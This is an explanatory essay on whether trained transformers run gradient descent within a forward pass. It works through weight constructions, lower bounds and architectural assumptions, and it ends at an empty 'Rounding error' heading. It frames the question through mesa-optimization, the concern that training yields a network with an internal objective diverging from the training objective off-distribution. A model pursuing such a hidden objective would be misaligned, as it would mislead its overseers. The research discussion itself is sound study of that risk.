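# What existence proofs of in-forward-pass optimization establish about trained networks

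## Optimization inside a forward pass, and three questions about it

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer's output depends on its input and its weights, the many adjustable numbers set during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. Even so, a model can often do a new task after a few examples in its prompt. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed that the forward pass itself carries out a small learning algorithm on those examples. Their main candidate is gradient descent, the general method developers use to train the network.

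Part of the case for this proposal is an existence proof, a proof that at least one weight setting with a given property exists. Researchers wrote down transformer weights by hand and proved that a network with those weights performs steps of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. It is much less clear how much this establishes about networks produced by ordinary training. The answer bears on a long-standing concern in AI safety that training might produce networks that run their own optimizers.

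### How a transformer processes a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and each layer in turn then modifies these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back, so whatever an early layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations and, unlike the weights, they are different for every prompt.

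Layers come in two types. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention layer moves information from one position to another. Most research on in-prompt gradient descent concerns attention layers.

An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three separate weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the inner product of that position's query with the key of each position in view (in a language model, the position itself and everything before it). The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth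 weight matrix, the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws information from, while the values and output projection determine what information it passes on.

### In-context learning

A network does in-context learning when it uses examples in its prompt to do a new task without any change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the everyday example of a prompt that pairs the French words "maison" and "chat" with "house" and "cat" and ends with "chien". The model continues with "dog".

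A model that has seen plenty of French during training may only have recognized a familiar task here. To get around this, Garg and colleagues used numerical prompts. A simple one would pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then give 4 and leave the answer blank. The hidden rule is "multiply by three", so the answer is 12. In the experiments, each input was a list of 20 numbers, and each prompt had its own randomly drawn linear rule. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on such prompts and tested it on rules that were not in its training data. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, its squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to the error of the best possible method for this problem, least squares, which finds the linear rule that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples.

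Memorization cannot explain the result. The network saw about 32 million rules in training, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of around 0.2. The network must therefore compute its answer from the examples, but the scores do not show how. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that an in-context learner takes in a dataset and returns predictions, as any standard learning algorithm does, so least squares itself would count as an in-context learner.

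### Gradient descent with the weights held still

Gradient descent reduces an error in small steps. Take a linear model that predicts y as W times x, and measure its error on N examples by the squared loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One step of gradient descent moves W the opposite way:

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. On the toy prompt, with W starting at 0 and η at 0.2, the first three steps take W to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, each halving the remaining distance to 3. The prediction for the input 4 starts at 0 and rises to 6, 9 and 10.5, approaching 12. Least squares computes 12 directly with a closed formula.

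An ordinary program stores W in memory and overwrites it at every step. A transformer's weights are fixed during a forward pass, so any such steps would have to take place in the activations. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, suggest one of the ways this could work, in which the activations encode a small model, such as the number W above, and the forward pass updates this model as it takes in the examples.

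Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, do without a stored W and change the data. Moving W from 0 to 1.5 lowers the loss by exactly as much as leaving W alone and subtracting from each target what the step has just accounted for. In the toy prompt the targets 3 and 6 shrink to 1.5 and 3, and a further layer can repeat the operation on what is left. Meanwhile the prediction for the query, the input whose answer is missing, changes by

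ΔW·x_query = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x_query)

This is a sum of the examples' current errors, each weighted by the inner product of that example's input with the query input. An attention head without the softmax computes a sum of the same form, with the example inputs as keys, the query input as the query and the errors as values. This match allowed von Oswald and colleagues to write down weights for a single attention layer that performs one step.

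### The outer optimizer and the possible inner one

Two optimizations are easy to confuse here. The outer one is training. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a standard variant of gradient descent adjusted the transformer's weights to lower its average prediction error over a stream of new regression tasks. The inner one, if it exists, happens within a single forward pass. It would fit a linear model to the examples in one prompt, and that fit would not carry over to the next prompt. We know the outer optimizer exists because a programmer wrote it, while the inner one is a hypothesis about what the trained weights compute.

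Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for this situation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. They worried that this internal objective could agree with the training objective on the training data but differ from it on other data. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed routine for reducing squared error fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

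Hubinger and colleagues also argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behavior alone. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer already did the searching. Similarly, a network can predict as well as an optimizer would without running one.

### Expressivity, learnability and identifiability

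Claims about optimizers inside transformers mix three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether some weights can implement an optimizer in a forward pass, whether training finds such weights, and whether we could tell if it had.

Expressivity concerns which computations an architecture can carry out under some choice of weights. The best-known expressivity result is the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions around 1989. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the weights, and its basic form doesn't specify how many units a particular function needs. Few people would take it as evidence that a particular network has learned a particular function. Writing weights by hand that implement gradient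 descent gives a far more specific result, but it is still a result about expressivity.

Learnability concerns whether a given training procedure, on given data, reaches weights that carry out a computation. Expressivity is necessary for this, since training cannot reach weights that do not exist, but it is not sufficient. *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, a survey of language-model theory by Liu, Makkuva and Lee, makes the same distinction, noting that results about what a model can represent do not explain whether or how training reaches the weights that represent it.

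The standard example of the gap is parity, the function that indicates whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. They proved that the network could represent every one of them, but with around 30 input bits, training did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. It failed because the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and so carries almost no information about which one to learn.

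Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, later proved a stronger statement about any single parity over enough bits. A hidden layer of k + 1 units can compute a parity over k bits exactly. But gradient descent with added random noise, from a standard random starting point, follows a path close to a random walk and learns nothing useful unless the number of steps or some other quantity, such as the network's width, grows exponentially with k. The theorem's constants are so large that it guarantees nothing below about 165 bits for a run of 10,000 steps, so the 2017 experiment is better evidence for small problems.

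Some methods learn parity easily. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, recovers the relevant bits from a modest number of examples. Shoshani and Shamir also cite work in which ordinary stochastic gradient descent learns any parity, given a sufficiently contrived architecture and starting point. A claim about learnability therefore has to include the architecture, training procedure and data, because it may fail if any of them changes.

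Identifiability concerns whether the available observations of a network are enough to determine its weights or its algorithm. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. Someone comparing two stimuli might switch rapidly between them or process both at once. *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* fits its data with a switching model, but notes that a parallel model makes identical predictions once its time-dependent parameters are rescaled. More data of the same sort would not distinguish the two models, though a different sort of observation might. In *Visual word recognition*, the experimenters limited processing time with a visual mask and measured how accurately people judged each of two words. Success on one word came at the expense of the other, as expected if people can process only one word at a time. Even this did not quite rule out parallel processing, since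 people might divide their attention so unevenly that they nearly ignore one word.

An observer has an advantage with a neural network, because they can inspect every weight and activation. But on the toy prompt, gradient descent with enough steps and the least-squares formula both give 12, so the observer can't determine from the answer alone which method produced it. Looking inside the network helps only if the observer knows what would count as a gradient step there, and different weight settings can give the same output on every input.

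### From "can implement" to "learn by"

The question took its present form over a few months in 2022. In August, Garg and colleagues reported that transformers could match least squares, but did not settle how they do it. In September, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) addressed the concern that in-context learning might be mesa-optimization. The researchers had seen no evidence of mesa-optimizers, and they proposed a simpler mechanism, at least for small models, called induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

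Akyürek and colleagues followed in November with a paper that separated expressivity from learnability, asking which learning algorithms a transformer can implement and which ones training discovers. They proved that a certain number of layers and hidden units is enough "to implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, and warned that trained networks might use other algorithms. They then compared trained networks with textbook methods and found close matches in the linear case.

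Von Oswald and colleagues went further in a paper that first appeared that December, whose title omits the word "can". They write in one section heading that linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, "can" emulate gradient descent, and in the next that trained transformers "do" mimic it. Experiments on small networks support "do" for simple regression tasks. The paper's formal hypothesis is much wider and covers in-context learning in transformers trained on sequence prediction generally. They did say that they expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They also wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", which tied a result about regression directly to the safety debate.

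In the same month, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the claim to pretrained language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They described in-context learning as implicit finetuning, equivalent to a little further training on the examples in the prompt. Their derivation omits the softmax, which the models they tested use. Their evidence from the models themselves was that in-context learning and actual finetuning had similar effects on six text-classification datasets, but two different algorithms can also produce similar effects.

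## What a weight construction proves

The best-known of these constructions, Proposition 1 of von Oswald et al., uses a single layer of linear self-attention and is short enough to check by hand.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Each example in the prompt becomes a single token (x, y), the input x followed by the target y. The query becomes a token of the same shape, with a starting value in place of the unknown target. The match with gradient descent is exact only with this token format and with the softmax removed from attention. Ordinary text does not come in this format, and ordinary attention includes a softmax.

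The layer takes its gradient step by changing the targets and leaving W alone, so it has to make this change to every token:

(xⱼ, yⱼ) → (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

Four matrices are enough. W₀ stands for the initial linear model.

- The key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q are identical. Each keeps x and replaces y with zero, so the score between two tokens is the inner product of their inputs.
- The value matrix W_V replaces x with zero and y with W₀x − y, the initial model's error on that example.
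- The output projection P multiplies the result by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of examples.

With these weights, the layer adds (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ) to the last entry of token j. This equals −ΔWxⱼ, the change we wanted. The query's last entry starts at −W₀x_query and ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x_query, which is the updated model's prediction with the wrong sign. A final multiplication by −1 corrects the sign.

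Suppose each input has two numbers and each target has one. The context tokens are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), so the input (1, 0) has target 2 and the input (0, 1) has target −1. The query token is (1, 1, 0). The initial model is zero, the learning rate is 1 and N is 2. W_K and W_Q then keep the first two entries of a token and set the third to zero. W_V sets the first two to zero and flips the sign of the third, and P halves every entry.

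| Token | Key | Value | Score with the query | Token after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, −0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0), the query | none | none | none | (1, 1, −0.5) |

Both examples have a score of 1 with the query, so the layer adds their values, −2 and 1, to get −1. P halves this, and the query's last entry becomes −0.5. After the sign flip, the prediction is 0.5.

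Ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer. Starting from zero, its first step is ΔW = ½ × [2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1)] = (1, −0.5), which predicts 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the input (1, 1). The linear rule that fits both examples has coefficients 2 and −1 and predicts 1 for that input, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to 1.

The layer also changes the examples' targets from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5, the part the first step left unexplained. A second layer with the same weights works on these remainders and brings the prediction to 0.75, and a third brings it to 0.875. In general, K layers perform K steps. The keys and values have to come from the examples alone, because otherwise the query's own partial answer would enter the sum from the second layer on.

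### "There exist weights such that"

Proposition 1 establishes that, for this architecture and task, there is a single setting of the weights for which the layer's output matches one step of gradient descent on every prompt with N examples. If we could pick new weights for each prompt, the claim would be trivial, because we could write the answer into the weights.

The weights depend on the number of examples, N, because P contains the factor 1/N. A layer built for two examples takes a step twice as large as it should when given the same two examples twice. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that nothing explains how a trained model would arrive at this factor, which becomes infinite when the prompt contains no examples.

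Many constructions depend on the length of the input. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collect techniques for programming transformers by hand, and they let the weights depend on a maximum length as long as the construction's author accounts for the dependence. If there were no limit on this dependence, they warn, a construction could solve problems that no computer program can solve. In that case, the person choosing the weights would have put the answers in them.

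Shen and colleagues also separate two claims that the literature tends to run together, one about some weights and one about all pretrained weights. A claim about a particular training run falls between them:

- **Existence:** for a given task, there exist weights with which the transformer's in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent.
- **Training:** a given training procedure, on given data, yields weights with this property.
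- **Universality:** all weights that result from pretraining have this property, on every well-defined task.

If universality holds, every pretraining run yields weights that carry out optimization in the forward pass, and if even one run does, such weights exist. Neither inference works in reverse. Shen and colleagues read the work of Dai and colleagues on pretrained models as a claim of universality. They classify the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and of Akyürek and colleagues as existence claims, since neither includes a method for reaching the weights by training.

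The four matrices in the worked example have 36 entries in total. Proposition 1 specifies one set of values for these entries, and training could end at a different one.

A weight construction should change someone's view of trained networks most if they thought that a network with fixed weights could not run gradient descent, because it removes their main reason for thinking that trained networks don't. Someone who already assumed it was possible learns very little about trained networks from the construction.

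### Constructions for other algorithms

Gradient descent on a linear model is only one of the algorithms that researchers have written into transformer weights.

Akyürek and colleagues used a transformer closer to the standard one, with softmax and MLPs. They started from four basic operations: copying entries from one token to another, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant. A single layer can do any one of these, so a stack of layers can run a program built from them. One gradient step on one example takes a fixed number of layers, however many numbers each input contains.

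They also wrote weights for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Its closed-form solution requires inverting a matrix. Their construction avoids a full inversion with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when one more example arrives. For inputs with d numbers, this network's width (the number of entries in each token's vector) grows with d², while the width needed for the gradient step grows with d.

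*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a much longer list. Its transformers replace the softmax with a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. For ridge regression, they need at most three heads per layer. The number of layers grows with the condition number κ, which measures how unevenly the inputs spread across directions and equals 1 when they spread evenly. If κ is 5 and the permitted error is 2% of the largest possible prediction, the paper's formula gives 41 layers.

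Similar theorems exist for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and for the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Transformers can also approximate gradient descent on a two-layer neural network, using two transformer layers per step. The guarantee is weaker in this case because the small errors in each step can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas they add up only linearly when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

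In the convex case, Bai and colleagues' construction stores the current coefficients in every token and updates them layer by layer, while the construction in Proposition 1 stores no coefficients and changes the targets instead. So two constructions of the same algorithm can have quite different activations.

The same paper shows that one transformer can choose between algorithms. In one design, the network splits the examples into a training set and a validation set and runs several algorithms on the training set. Three more layers then compare the algorithms' errors on the validation set and blend the predictors that did about as well as the best. In another design, a single attention layer with six heads checks whether every target is 0 or 1. With the same weights, the network does logistic regression if they all are, and almost always does least squares if the targets vary continuously.

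*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction for a faster method, Newton's iteration. Least squares needs the inverse of a matrix S determined by the inputs. Newton's iteration starts from a rough guess M at this inverse and repeatedly replaces it with 2M − MSM. In the construction, each token carries x and Mx. An attention layer computes Mx − ½MSMx, and the MLP after it doubles the result, which completes one iteration.

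On the worked prompt, S is the identity matrix. If M starts at half the identity, the initial guess and the first three steps of Newton's iteration give predictions of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9375 and 0.996. The first four steps of gradient descent give 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's iteration squares it.

Later constructions go further:

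- Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, approximate second-order methods, the family to which Newton's iteration belongs, for logistic regression. They also fit one Newton step for inverting a matrix into two layers of linear attention.
- Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Deep Optimizers*, simulate the training of a deeper network. For L gradient steps on a network with N layers, they use (2N + 4)L transformer layers, so ten steps on a three-layer network take 100.
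- *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) modifies the architecture slightly so that a transformer can run gradient descent on a smaller transformer inside it.
- *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the idea to operators, which turn one function into another. Its theorem has the familiar form: there exist step sizes such that the network's layers follow gradient descent.

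These algorithms are rival explanations of what a trained network does, yet one architecture can run many of them. Bai and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both use ReLU attention followed by MLPs. That architecture can also run the construction in Proposition 1, because two ReLU heads can act together as one linear head. One head passes on the positive scores and the other, with its signs reversed, passes on the negative ones. A sufficiently deep and wide ReLU transformer could therefore run gradient descent, ridge regression, the Lasso or Newton's iteration, depending on its weights.

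It is hard to infer what trained networks do from any one construction, because the same reasoning would apply to constructions for other algorithms. If a construction for gradient descent were evidence that trained transformers use it, a construction for Newton's iteration would be evidence that they use Newton's iteration.

Von Oswald and colleagues stress that their construction needs only one layer per step and is much simpler than the one by Akyürek and colleagues. Training may be more likely to find a simple construction than a complicated one, but that claim needs its own evidence. A simple construction does have a clear practical advantage, since researchers can compare it with trained weights entry by entry.

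### Possibility and upper bounds

A weight construction can refute a claim that something is impossible, even if no real network resembles it, because one counterexample is enough. Proposition 1 shows that a network can run a learning algorithm while its weights stay fixed, so learning doesn't have to mean changing the weights. A single forward pass has no loop, but it can still carry out optimization because a stack of layers can replace the loop. The number of layers then limits the number of steps.

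A construction also gives an upper bound on the resources an algorithm requires. In the construction of Fu and colleagues, k Newton iterations take at most k + 8 layers. Three of the eight extra layers set up the first guess, and five read out the prediction. The width grows in proportion to the number of entries in each input.

The minimum number of layers needed may be lower than the number a construction uses. Fu and colleagues point out that an earlier construction for Newton's iteration used 13 layers per iteration, or 130 for ten iterations. Their own uses 18 layers for the same ten iterations. The reduction came from a more efficient construction, not from any change in what transformers can do.

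For the same reason, an upper bound on the number of layers needed doesn't predict how much a trained network will compute with its layers. Fu and colleagues' construction can fit four Newton iterations into 12 layers. The 12-layer network they trained appeared to advance by about three iterations in each of its middle layers, so it can't have been following their construction layer by layer.

### Lower bounds

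Failing to find a construction does not show that none exists. Proving that an architecture can't run an algorithm requires ruling out every possible weight setting, and a failed search covers only the designs that someone thought of. The drop from 13 layers per iteration to one shows how much researchers can miss. Failed training runs don't prove impossibility either, because suitable weights may exist that training does not reach, as happens with parity.

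*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) comes closer to an impossibility result. It studies a task in which the network predicts the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the last k symbols. The natural mechanism for this task is a generalized induction head. Under an assumption about how the attention layers behave, the paper proves that transformers without MLPs need a number of heads proportional to k to build one. As the paper notes, this does not rule out solving the task with a significantly different mechanism. It also proves that a constant number of layers is enough for any k once the network has additional nonlinearities.

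An unconditional lower bound reverses the quantifiers of a construction, so that for every choice of weights of a given size, the network fails on at least one prompt.

The worked example is enough to prove that a single linear-attention layer can't solve some pairs of prompts with the same weights, even though it can solve each one with different weights. If we multiply every number in the two examples by the same factor γ and leave the query alone, the examples still follow the same linear rule, so the right answer is still 1. In a single linear-attention layer, each example affects the query's last entry through one key and one value, and both grow in proportion to γ. The prediction is therefore cγ², where c is a constant that depends on the weights. To be right when γ is 1, c has to be 1, but to be right when γ is 2, it has to be ¼. Setting c to 0.4 minimizes the larger of the two errors,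 but the prediction is still off by 60% in both cases.

This argument covers all weights, so no layer of this kind solves both prompts, however it was trained. An existence proof doesn't extend to trained networks in this way, because it shows only that some weights work, and training might not produce them.

*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this sort for linear and ReLU attention. The result covers regression problems whose inputs vary in scale and direction. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss across all the problems, which is 4 for the two prompts above. If the network has fewer layers than a constant times log κ, for any choice of weights there is a problem on which its error is a substantial fraction of the correct answer.

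The bound is higher for weights shaped like those in Proposition 1, which leave the inputs unchanged and update only the targets. The number of layers they need grows with √κ rather than log κ. The gap is large for varied problems. When κ rises from 100 to 10,000, √κ grows tenfold but log κ only doubles.

In both cases a construction nearly matches the lower bound. Gatmiry and colleagues note that Newton's iteration solves the general problem with a number of layers that grows with log κ. For the restricted weights, they give their own construction, based on Chebyshev iteration, a faster relative of gradient descent. These constructions give upper bounds on the necessary depth. Together, the upper and lower bounds determine how that depth grows with κ, which neither could do alone.

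Other lower bounds leave a wider gap. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) considers networks that predict the next value in a noisy sequence, where each value is roughly a fixed multiple of the one before. It proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do this accurately, even as the sequence becomes arbitrarily long. It does not settle whether depth must grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

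Some lower bounds don't depend on the form of attention. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) considers attention layers that can each draw on only the most recent L positions. After D layers, a prediction can depend on at most 1 + D(L − 1) of the original tokens, or 199 tokens for two layers and a window of 100 positions. No weights can recover information from outside that range, whether the attention is linear or softmax.

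## The assumptions behind the constructions: token format, attention and numerical precision

Proposition 1 assumes a particular token format and attention without the softmax. It also assumes that the number of examples in the prompt is fixed in advance, that every example can attend to every other, and that the arithmetic has no rounding error. Most of these assumptions can be dropped by using more layers or heads, or by accepting lower accuracy. The exception is that the prompt has to supply numerical inputs and targets, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

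### Input and target in one token

In Proposition 1, the attention head takes an example's input and its error from the same token. Suppose the prompt instead alternates between input tokens (x, 0) and target tokens (0, y), and the initial model is zero. Each input token then has the right score but a value of zero, and each target token has the right value but a score of zero, so every term in the sum is zero and the layer does nothing.

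Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues fixes this by adding an attention layer that copies each target into the token of its input. Every token carries a position code, a vector with a 1 in the slot for its own position and zeros elsewhere. The key matrix keeps this code and the query matrix shifts it by one slot, so a token's query has an inner product of 1 with the next token's key and 0 with all other keys. The value matrix passes on the next token's contents, and the layer writes them over the position code. Each input token then holds x and y in separate coordinates, as Proposition 1 requires. A second head can set the leftover target tokens to zero.

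The proposition also covers softmax attention, but softmax requires much larger scores. Among 20 tokens, if the neighbor has a score of 1 and the other nineteen have scores of 0, the neighbor gets a softmax weight of only about 0.13. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that weight to 0.999.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a network with two attention layers on prompts of this alternating kind. Its error fell to that of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer copies and only the second does gradient descent. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs, and its speed varied widely between random initializations. Before the error dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighboring token but not to the others. This is indirect evidence of copying, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

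Training failed with linear attention in the first layer, so that layer had to use softmax. Proposition 3 guarantees that suitable weights also exist for linear attention, so this is a small case of training failing to reach them.

The copying layer uses the token that comes next, which most language models don't allow. An easy fix is to have each target token copy the input before it instead.

Ordinary language raises a harder problem. In the prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", a copying layer could bring each pair together only if something determines which tokens are inputs and which are targets. Strict alternation does this in the regression prompts. In text, an example can span many tokens, its answer can be several words long, and many prompts contain no examples. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that in language any two tokens, adjacent or not, could serve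 as an input and a target.

They also show that the inputs don't have to be raw numbers. In their Proposition 2, an MLP first turns each input x into a list of features m(x), and the attention layer then takes a gradient step on

(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

This lets the network fit curves as well as straight lines. In a language model, m(x) could be the vector that earlier layers have built for a word.

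The theorem still takes the features and targets as given. To apply it to a language model, we would have to specify which coordinates of the residual stream hold the features and which hold the target. We would also have to explain why the loss would be a squared distance when the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. No construction provides these answers, which would be empirical claims about a particular trained model. Without them, we can't use Proposition 1 to conclude anything about how that model handles text.

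### A fixed number of examples

The weights contain the factor 1/N, so they are set for one number of examples. If each of the two examples in the worked prompt appears k times and the weights don't change, each layer multiplies the remaining error by 1 − k/2. With k = 2, the prediction is exact after one layer. With k = 4, it alternates between 0 and 2 and never converges, and with k = 5, the size of the error grows by half at every layer.

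Real transformers don't need this factor because softmax already divides by a total, so the fixed N is a side effect of removing the softmax. When all the scores are equal, softmax returns the plain average of the values, however many there are. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that networks with softmax attention generalized to prompts longer than those used in training. Networks with linear attention generalized poorly to longer prompts because they depend on an explicit length factor.

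Other constructions depend on N more heavily. Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that compute the least-squares line in closed form when each input is a single number. The slope of that line is the covariance of inputs and targets divided by the variance of the inputs. Attention can't divide, so Hagiwara uses layer normalization, a standard component that Proposition 1 leaves out. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

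The first layer computes the average input and target, and the second computes the covariance and variance and divides the covariance by the variance. The weights include factors such as 1/(RN) and R²N, where R is a constant that must be very large. With 20 examples and an R of 400, these factors are 1/8,000 and 3.2 million. Hagiwara notes that the weights must therefore be either close to zero or extremely large. Even so, he reports that a trained network used this method when its training target was the least-squares answer and a penalty favored small weights.

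### Causal masking

Most current language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. With a single layer, the mask doesn't affect the prediction, because the query comes last and can attend to every example. But a second layer needs the first to have updated every target using all the examples, and under a mask, the first example's new target depends on that example alone.

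*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) works out what the weights of Proposition 1 compute in each case. Without a mask, the prediction approaches least squares as the number of layers grows. With a mask, it approaches the result of online gradient descent, which takes one step on each example in turn. Each step is just large enough to fit the newest example perfectly, even if this worsens the fit to earlier ones.

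A prompt might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, then give 4 as the query. No single coefficient fits both examples, and least squares gives a coefficient of 2.2 and a prediction of 8.8. The masked network ends with a coefficient of 2, which fits only the second example, and predicts 8. If the examples are reversed, it ends with 3 and predicts 12. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole set predicts 8.8 in either order. Researchers have since used this difference to test pretrained language models.

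Online gradient descent normally needs steps that shrink over time to settle on the best answer. These steps don't shrink, so Ding and colleagues conclude that even unlimited examples don't guarantee convergence. They checked this on noise-free problems with 16 numbers per input and 40 examples. The masked network's squared error on new queries stayed above 0.1 no matter how many layers they added, while the unmasked network's error kept falling. Even with unlimited layers, the masked network needed more than 100 examples to get its error below 0.01, and it did worse when the inputs were not centered on zero. Dividing by the number of examples in view, instead of by N, did not help.

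They also pretrained T5 language models with and without a mask over the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the largest model scored 39.5% without the mask and 30.5% with it. This fits their theory, but letting examples attend to each other could help for many reasons unrelated to gradient descent. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that unmasked transformers are provably more powerful than masked ones at recognizing formal languages, as long as the model doesn't write out intermediate steps.

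Causal masking breaks Proposition 1's implementation of gradient descent, but other implementations still work. The construction by Bai and colleagues stores the current coefficients in the tokens and leaves the examples unchanged. Such a network can keep a set of coefficients at the last position, which can attend to every example, and use them to compute each example's error at every layer. This requires extra coordinates for the coefficients and a final multiplication by the query input.

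### Removing the softmax

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a softmax head can only output a weighted average. In the worked prompt, whose examples have the targets 2 and −1, let the query be (−1, 1). The correct answer is then −3, and one gradient step predicts −1.5. The query's inner products with the two example inputs are −1 and 1, so softmax gives the targets weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and their weighted average is −0.64. No weighted average of 2 and −1 can be below −1. Linear attention reaches −1.5 because it can give the first target a negative weight.

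Softmax can still imitate linear attention, because the exponential function is nearly a straight line close to zero. If we multiply every score s by a small number ε, the weight on example i becomes approximately

1/N + (ε/N)(sᵢ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score. The 1/N is the same for every example and contributes only the plain average of the values. Subtracting that average and dividing by ε leaves the sum that linear attention computes, with the scores centered on their mean. With ε at 0.1, the weights in the example are 0.450 and 0.550, and the head's output is 0.3505. Subtracting the plain average, 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives −1.495, very close to the −1.5 of a gradient step.

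*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) describes how a network could do this. One attention layer sets all its scores to zero to compute the plain sum of the tokens. A second uses the shrunken scores and enlarged values. MLPs then subtract the unwanted average and undo the centering, and the number of MLP layers grows logarithmically with the number of tokens. This construction replaces one linear layer with two softmax layers and a stack of MLPs, leaving an error proportional to ε.

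A pair of heads does almost the same thing more efficiently. One head multiplies its scores by ε and the other by −ε, and the layer subtracts the second output from the first. The plain averages cancel, and so does the largest part of the approximation error. Von Oswald et al. proposed this correction and saw it in the weights of a trained two-head layer. He et al. found a similar split into positive and negative heads in their trained networks. He et al. describe the result as debiased gradient descent because the scores remain centered.

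*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows that, even without shrinking the scores, a softmax head behaves much like a linear one when the examples in the prompt far outnumber the entries in each input, because random variation averages out. The approximation fails when the two numbers are comparable, so it would not apply to the experiments of Garg and colleagues, which had 20 entries per input and at most 40 examples.

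*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) keeps the softmax and shows that, for classification, a softmax layer can perform a step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and here it falls off with the distance between them. The learning rate depends on the examples and on where the query lies relative to them. Ordinary gradient descent updates one model with one learning rate and then uses that model for every query. If each query has its own rate, the answers no longer come from a single updated model, and "gradient descent" means something weaker than it does in Proposition 1.

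### Rounding error

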